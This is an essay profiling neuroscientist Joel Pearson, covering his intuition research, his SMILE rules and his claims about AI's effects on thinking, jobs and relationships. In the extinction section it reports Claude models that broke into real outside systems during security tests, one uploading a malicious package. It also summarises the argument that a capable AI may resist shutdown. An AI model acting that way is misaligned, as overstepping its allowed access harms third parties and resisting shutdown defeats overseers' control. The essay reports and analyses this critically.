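Researchers on expertise had already developed a more useful test for everyday hunches. Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, and had worked with financial traders. Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses, whose quick judgements are often good. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they largely agreed. A hunch deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. A person's confidence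 in a hunch is not a reliable guide to whether it is right.

A nurse on a busy ward often meets both conditions, since she sees many patients and finds out within hours or days how they fared. An investor with twenty years' experience may meet neither, because share prices are hard to predict and a profit doesn't show whether the hunch behind it was good.

Pearson's dot task was far more regular than either job because the picture always matched the answer. Unsurprisingly, participants' confidence and accuracy rose together. In a stock market, people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

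### The Intuition Toolkit

Pearson turned his research into advice in *The Intuition Toolkit*, which Simon & Schuster Australia published in January 2024. He begins with the Australian climber Jon Muir, who was near the summit of Everest in 1984 when he felt what he called "a sinking dis-ease" and turned back with one companion. The other two climbers went on and later fell to their deaths, narrowly missing Muir. Pearson argues that Muir's brain had learned from years of climbing which signs of wind, cloud and snow predict trouble. That is plausible, but the story is weak evidence for it, because people rarely retell cases in which an uneasy climber turned back and his friends reached the top and came home safely.

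The book's five rules, which form the acronym SMILE, are mostly about when to ignore a hunch. In *The Intuition Toolkit by Joel Pearson*, Simms-Reeve describes a flowchart in which the reader takes three deep breaths and then answers five questions. Answering "yes" to any of them, such as whether emotions are running too high, means the reader should not use intuition.

Suppose a café owner is interviewing a barista with a good CV, and ten minutes in she feels uneasy about him. She could apply the rules like this:

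- Self-awareness: She checks her own mood. If she has just had a row with a supplier, the unease may have nothing to do with the applicant, and she should wait until she has calmed down. Great happiness would be a reason to wait too.
- Mastery: She has hired dozens of baristas and seen how they worked out, so she passes. A first-time owner would not.
- Impulses and addiction: She asks whether she merely wants to end the interview and check her phone, or is reacting to the uncertainty of hiring a stranger. Pearson regards fear of uncertainty as an instinct.
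- Low probability: If her worry is that he will rob the till, she should set the feeling aside and check his references, because such thefts are rare and easy to imagine vividly. Whether he can cope with a Saturday rush is something she has seen many times.
- Environment: If she is hiring for her usual café, she passes. If she is opening a branch in another country, where body language may differ, she should be much more careful.

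If she passes all five, her unease is worth taking seriously, perhaps by offering the applicant a trial shift before deciding. But she could pass all five and still be reacting to his accent, so prejudice needs its own question. Pearson discusses it separately, comparing a person who has absorbed old prejudices to an AI system trained on biased data. Her experience is also more one-sided than it looks, because she never learned how the people she turned away would have done.

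The low-probability rule conflicts with one of Pearson's own examples. He says not to use intuition for "anything around numbers or probabilities", and he extends the warning to exponential change in AI. But whether a ridge on Everest is too dangerous today is a question about probability, and Pearson thinks Muir was right to answer it by feel. A narrower rule, that people should distrust their feelings about events too rare for them to have learned from, would be easier to defend. It would cover shark attacks and lottery wins, and it follows from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

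Checking five rules also takes time, yet Pearson told Fairbank (2025), in *Can you trust your gut?*, that intuition is most useful for rapid decisions with ambiguous information. He recommends practising on small decisions, and keeping a diary of the feelings and outcomes, until the rules become automatic. The diary is also useful because it gives people a record of the hunches that failed.

Pearson says that the rules "naturally come out of the science", but other researchers did much of that science. The mastery rule draws most clearly on his own data, because his participants had to learn what the pictures meant before they could use them. The experiment in which he and his colleagues changed the pairing gives some support to the environment rule, but they changed what a cue meant, not where people used it. For changes of place, he points to evidence that students remember less in an exam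 room than in the bedroom where they studied.

The self-awareness rule relies on research into how people mistake the source of their excitement. Pearson's example is a first date at a climbing gym, where the couple felt amazing chemistry that was gone by their next date. Fairbank credits him with finding that strong emotions can drown out intuition, but the 2016 experiments, as Bingham describes them, did not compare anxious or elated people with calm ones. For the rule on low probability, Pearson cites the many psychological studies of how badly people judge odds. The rule on impulses and addiction follows mainly from his definition of intuition as learned.

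Reviewers have praised the book without examining any of this. Simms-Reeve, writing for a Queensland reviewers' group, called it thought-provoking and practical. Heisler, in a short book-trade notice also titled *The Intuition Toolkit*, praised the book's scientific approach and recommended it to fans of Malcolm Gladwell. The endorsements on Simon & Schuster's page for *The Intuition Toolkit* (2024) include one from Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, which had been a client of Pearson's consultancy. No academic journal seems to have reviewed the book. Heisler also highlights Pearson's warning, which he would soon repeat to much larger audiences, that people who hand all their decisions to AI may lose their intuition through disuse.

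## Public work on AI since ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Pearson expected a well-known psychologist, such as the American author Adam Grant, to explain what it would do to people. Instead, he told Money magazine, journalists kept going to computer scientists, who were world experts on the technology but "don't know about human behaviour". So he began speaking about it himself.

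Pearson's interest in AI is older than that account suggests. In an undated interview with the journalist Sam Westwood, he said AI was on the flat part of its exponential curve. They most likely spoke between about 2019 and late 2022, since Westwood introduces him as a member of the Future Minds Lab and the products they discuss are Siri, Alexa and Netflix recommendations. Pearson predicted assistants that would talk like a person and learn, from huge numbers of users, which tone of voice and time of day work best for influencing people. He wanted to run experiments in which volunteers thought they were talking to an advanced AI but were talking to a hidden human. He was already less worried about "Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, than about mental health.

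Pearson reached a much larger audience in April 2024 with *Scarier than killer robots*, an episode of the ABC radio programme *All in the Mind*. In the ABC's written version, *Artificial intelligence has psychological impacts our brains might not be ready for*, he says he had been pushing the psychological side because "I don't see anyone else talking about it". That was an exaggeration, as Sherry Turkle at MIT had been writing about people's attachments to machines since the 1980s.

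Pearson coined the title neurofuturist because neither neuroscience nor ordinary futurism, which he finds too focused on technology, described this work. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Human vs Machine*, a public talk on 2 June 2026, he gave the example of asking whether someone who knew enough about the brain could have predicted, ten years earlier, what social media would do to young people. His UNSW profile also lists him as Deputy Director of Human Readiness at the UNSW AI Institute. In 2025 he discussed the AI industry with the journalist Karen Hao at a university lecture, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Karen Hao*, and attended AI for Good, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. He recalls that the countries there talked about governance and the safety of AI models, and that none mentioned psychology.

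He returned to *All in the Mind* on 7 March 2026 and described the Geneva meeting (ABC News, *Is AI making our brains lazier?*, 2026). That interview and the June talk are the fullest accounts of his current views.

### Why he calls AI an intelligence revolution

Pearson compares AI to electricity, and thinks it is a basic mistake to compare it to the printing press or the internet. He told Money magazine that people first saw electricity as a better candle and failed to foresee electric motors, refrigeration and cinema. He expects AI to disrupt jobs, schools and relationships all at once, because they all depend on intelligence, which AI makes cheap and abundant. He calls this "the everything disruption".

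The electricity example shows that people underestimate a new technology with many uses, but it doesn't show that AI belongs in a category of its own, since electricity was also a technology. A better reason to put AI in its own category is that an AI agent can take a broad goal, work out the steps and carry them out while its owner is asleep, whereas earlier tools left the decisions to their users. Pearson describes such agents in both 2026 appearances.

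He also argues that people misjudge the speed of change because they think linearly. He told the UNSW audience that if someone could fold a sheet of paper 42 times, it would reach the Moon. This is correct, since a sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick would end up about 440,000 kilometres thick. He also said that AI doubles in "speed and capacity" every four to seven months. The closest thing to a source for this is research by METR, which tracks how long a software task AI models can complete. This is only one of many abilities, and the effects on society don't necessarily double at the same rate.

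Pearson says the bottleneck is now people, because companies hand out AI like any other software licence and don't reorganise their work around it. If AI laboratories stopped improving their models tomorrow, he would still expect the disruption to continue for a year or two as employers caught up.

In the meantime, he says, nobody can predict their own future, and the brain reacts to this as it would to a snake. There is good laboratory evidence that uncertainty is stressful. In a 2016 experiment at University College London, Archy de Berker and colleagues found that people were more stressed by a 50% chance of a painful electric shock than by the certainty of one. But they waited only a few seconds for the shock, while uncertainty about a career can last for years. Pearson's evidence for an "uncertainty pandemic" is mostly his own observations, including of students who queue up after his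 talks, some in tears, to ask whether their degree is still worth doing. However, people who come to a talk on AI and the future may be more worried than most.

Pearson advises people to practise noticing and naming their feelings, to breathe slowly while counting, and to reframe uncertainty as excitement, as people do on a roller coaster. The first two are easy and harmless. The roller coaster is a poor comparison for being made redundant, because riders choose to get on and know the ride will end.

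### Companions, fakes and false memories

Pearson's 2024 interview was largely about relationships. He described users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who were devastated when its maker toned down the erotic role-play and their "partner" no longer seemed the same. Other users, mainly men, bragged about abusing a chatbot that begged them not to switch it off. He said there was too little research to tell whether such habits carry over to relationships with people. His main objection to companion chatbots is that they never disagree or need anything, so a teenager who learns about relationships from one won't learn to compromise.

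By June 2026 he was supporting this worry with the claim that 50% of American teenagers use some kind of AI companion every day. The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. It found that 52% of teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, but only 13% did so daily. Pearson seems to have reported the first figure as daily use, which makes daily use look about four times as common as the survey found.

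Pearson argues that a deepfake video can go on influencing people after they learn that it is fake. Psychologists have found this many times with false written reports, and call it the continued influence effect. He expects the effect to be stronger with video because video engages more of the senses, and strongest when viewers know little about the person shown. He describes noticing something similar in himself in Dawson (2025), *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition*, an interview for the podcast *Humans + AI*. He had used OpenAI's Sora 2 to make videos of himself, including one in which he interviewed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. After watching them repeatedly, he briefly wondered whether he had done the things they showed.

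He thinks the same effect might be used as a treatment. Someone with a phobia might watch a video of themselves coping with what they fear, and he has suggested to clinical colleagues that they design studies of this. He also thinks AI could draw pictures for people with aphantasia as they read a novel, though he adds that many of them are happy without pictures.

### Cognitive offloading and cognitive upsizing

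Cognitive offloading, handing mental work to a tool, is much older than AI. AIhub's *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI* (2026) gives the example of a diary, which stores memories so that its owner doesn't have to. Pearson's usual example is satellite navigation, which has left many drivers worse at finding their own way. He compares using AI to wearing a robotic exoskeleton at the gym, because the weights move but the muscles don't grow. He told Dawson that after a day of giving work to AI, he finds the tasks he can't give away harder than usual.

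He often mentions the 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT that started much of the talk of AI "brain rot". Three groups of 18 people wrote essays, one group unaided, one with a search engine and one with ChatGPT (Young, 2026, *AI does rot the brain*). Electrodes on the scalp showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, and many of its members could not quote from the essay they had just finished. The study is good evidence that people think less about an essay when a machine writes it, but poor evidence of lasting harm. The researchers asked journalists not to use the phrase "brain rot".

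Studies of learning are more worrying. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code. Education researcher Jason Lodge sees a growing body of such evidence among students, according to the University of Queensland's *Almost 80% of Australian uni students now use AI* (2026).

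Pearson's word "atrophy" implies losing an ability one already had. The nearest evidence for that is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of the colonoscopies they did before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

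Together, these results suggest that a skill people hand to AI may weaken or never develop. That is a narrower claim than Pearson's, as none of the studies measured general intelligence. Pearson told the UNSW audience that blind outsourcing will lower people's IQ. He also repeated talk of a first generation to score lower than the one before, saying that this had "never happened before". But scores had fallen before. According to EducationHQ's *The 'stupidogenic society'*, James Flynn, best known for documenting the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, found that British teenagers' scores had been falling since the 1980s, decades before ChatGPT was released.

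Pearson recommends cognitive upsizing, which means outsourcing as much as possible to AI and immediately filling the time saved with "bigger, juicier problems". He says people should stop playing the violin and become the conductor. A student, for example, might plan an essay by hand, decide what is new in it, and then ask an AI model how a doctor or a professor would criticise the plan. Pearson doesn't tell people to stop using AI, because he thinks the pressure on students and employees to use it is too strong and those who abstained would be at a disadvantage.

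The essay advice is good, and it fits the finding about programmers who asked for explanations. The general rule is more doubtful. If thinking is like muscle, exercise strengthens only the muscles it uses, and a violinist who takes up conducting will get worse at the violin. Pearson's fellow speaker at UNSW, the leadership coach Barbara Wilby, addressed this more simply by suggesting that people regularly solve some problems without AI. The education writer Daisy Christodoulou likewise wants schools to be gymnasiums where children practise basic skills that daily life no longer rewards.

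Upsizing may also tire workers. The March episode of *All in the Mind* described a study by two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, who followed a 200-person American technology company for more than eight months. Employees who used AI took on wider roles and worked faster, much as Pearson recommends, but they also worked longer hours, and some showed signs of burnout.

### Unemployment, purpose and a spiral

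Pearson expects AI to shrink teams before it eliminates whole occupations, since one person with AI agents can do what five did before. He sees the fall in graduate jobs as an early sign of this. In June he described a possible rise in unemployment to 5%, 6% and then 7%, perhaps followed by a steep jump. He mentioned forecasts of 30% to 50% but said he didn't know whether unemployment would pass 10%.

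He and his colleagues have been modelling the effects of these job losses. In their unpublished model, unemployment increases anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts, substance abuse and loss of purpose. Each of these problems worsens the others, and addiction makes it harder to find another job, which keeps unemployment high. He told ABC News that the speed of the job losses makes a big difference, that the model has not shown a specific point of no return, and that it is meant to show how the problems interact, not to produce accurate numbers.

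The interactions are real, but the spiral would get "out of control" only if each round of job losses were at least as big as the one before. Suppose every 100 job losses cause enough illness and addiction that another 20 people lose their jobs. Those 20 lead to 4 more, then fewer than 1, and the total settles at 125. That is a quarter more job losses than a simple forecast would give, and a good reason to fund mental health services early. Whether a runaway spiral could happen depends on the strength of each link, which Pearson says is hard to model.

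Many people who expect mass unemployment favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Pearson doubts that it would be enough, because people also need purpose. He gives two pieces of evidence for this and overstates the strength of both.

He told ABC News that studies link having a purpose to a "drop by about 140%" in deaths from all causes, which is impossible because a 100% drop would mean that nobody died. He then said that people without purpose are about 140% more likely to die. That is close to a result from Aliya Alimujiang and colleagues (2019), who followed nearly 7,000 Americans over 50. Those with the least sense of purpose died at 2.43 times the rate of those with the most (143% higher). This figure compares only the two extremes. The researchers adjusted for people's health at the start, but an undiagnosed illness can reduce someone's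 sense of purpose. Randy Cohen and colleagues pooled ten studies in 2016 and found that a strong sense of purpose was associated with about a 17% lower risk of death.

He also says that retirement is bad for people's health. In 2013, Iris van der Heide and colleagues reviewed long-term studies and found contradictory results for physical health, and strong evidence that retirement improves mental health.

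Purpose matters to people, and losing a job involuntarily is very different from retiring, but a basic income doesn't stop anyone from working. As an alternative, Pearson proposes that people own small ventures built around projects they care about, with AI and robots doing much of the labour. Most new ventures fail, so a guaranteed income would make his plan much easier to follow.

### A change plan for a country

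Pearson wants governments to use change management to help whole populations adapt to AI over the next ten to twenty years. Companies that change the way they work often hire specialists in this field, who explain the reasons to staff, deal with resistance, run small trials and make the new way feel normal. Ordinary plans cover one change and then let things settle, so he thinks a plan for AI would have to repeat the process continually, with much more support for mental health. His group has written a national plan along these lines. Celebrity Speakers, a New Zealand bureau that takes bookings for him, says he briefs state and federal politicians.

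He told the UNSW audience that people need such help even when a change is welcome. He gave the example of lottery winners whose lives fell apart, which he said led lottery companies to bring in change specialists. Sudden wealth clearly ruins some people, but a large Swedish study published in 2020 found that big winners were more satisfied with their lives for at least a decade.

He told Dawson that professional help raises the success of a company's change by about 600%, and that the same logic should apply to a nation. He gave no source, but the number resembles one long promoted by Prosci, a company that sells change-management training and surveys practitioners, who are not neutral judges of whether their work helps.

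Applying the idea to a country is even harder than applying it to a company. A company's managers can choose a goal, and staff who dislike it can leave, but Australians have not agreed on what they want from AI. Many would reasonably object to a programme that treated their opposition to losing their jobs as "resistance" they needed help to get through. The useful parts of the idea are more ordinary: telling people early what is likely to happen, offering free help with stress, and testing policies on a small scale before they are urgently needed.

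### Extinction as a hypothesis

Pearson told the UNSW audience that people should "absolutely pay attention" to the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, which he called a hypothesis with a "nonzero probability". But he said that it depends on several assumptions and on a lot of anthropomorphism, or attributing human or animal motives to machines. He therefore ranks it behind the disruption of work and relationships, which has already begun.

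People who worry most about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, would dispute the charge of anthropomorphism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, warned in 2008 against assuming that an AI would have human motives. The standard argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known, is that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable enough system may therefore resist control for practical reasons, without hatred or ambition. It is also odd for Pearson to make the charge, since he likes to compare AI to an alien species coming to live on Earth.

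Three months after his talk, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

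People can worry about that without imagining a machine with human feelings. Extinction caused by AI remains a hypothesis, as Pearson says, but the incidents show that misalignment is among the harms already under way, so his distinction between present and future problems no longer separates it from the others.

His own argument about exponential change also counts against his ranking. If people are bad at seeing what is coming because they extrapolate from the present, then ranking something second because it isn't happening yet is poorly justified. This matters most for extinction, since no one could learn from the first case. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance of AI wiping out humans at 10% to 20%, according to a news clip in the March episode.

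Pearson has a better defence in what he saw at Geneva. If governments already have people working on model safety but hardly anyone working on the psychology of mass unemployment, one more psychologist will do more good on the second problem, even if the first is worse. That supports dividing the work, but it doesn't justify calling a plan for humans "the only plan that actually matters", as the summary of his TEDxSydney talk has him doing.

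### Selling readiness

Much of this work is commercial. Pearson gives keynote speeches to companies, and his UNSW profile adds KPMG, Pinterest and Miro to the clients he had before ChatGPT. The sales pitch is more aggressive than his public talks. ICMI, another speakers' bureau, tells leaders on its page *Professor Joel Pearson* to "adapt now or risk being left behind" and offers them an AI-specific change model. The page also includes a testimonial from a client, Sharp & Carter, whose audience came away "in equal parts excited about and terrified of" the AI revolution.

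Pearson sells preparation for disruption by AI, which gives him a reason to believe that the disruption will be large. This doesn't make him wrong, and he was worried about AI before there was much of a market for such preparation. But it is a reason to check his numbers, especially as the ones for teenagers, IQ and purpose all err on the alarming side.

Pearson himself has raised a more serious problem, that people who help companies adopt AI "are going to accelerate human job losses". He told ABC News that he realised this late in 2025, when he was starting to move into that business. He called it a moment of existential crisis and "pulled back for a minute", because he thinks the transition will hurt less if it happens slowly. Yet the UNSW Centre for Ideas notice for his June 2026 talk still describes him as "helping companies prepare for the disruptive change of the AI revolution". Preparing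 staff for change can spare them much distress. But if poor change management has been holding back job losses, as he argues, a company that follows his advice well will probably need fewer people sooner.
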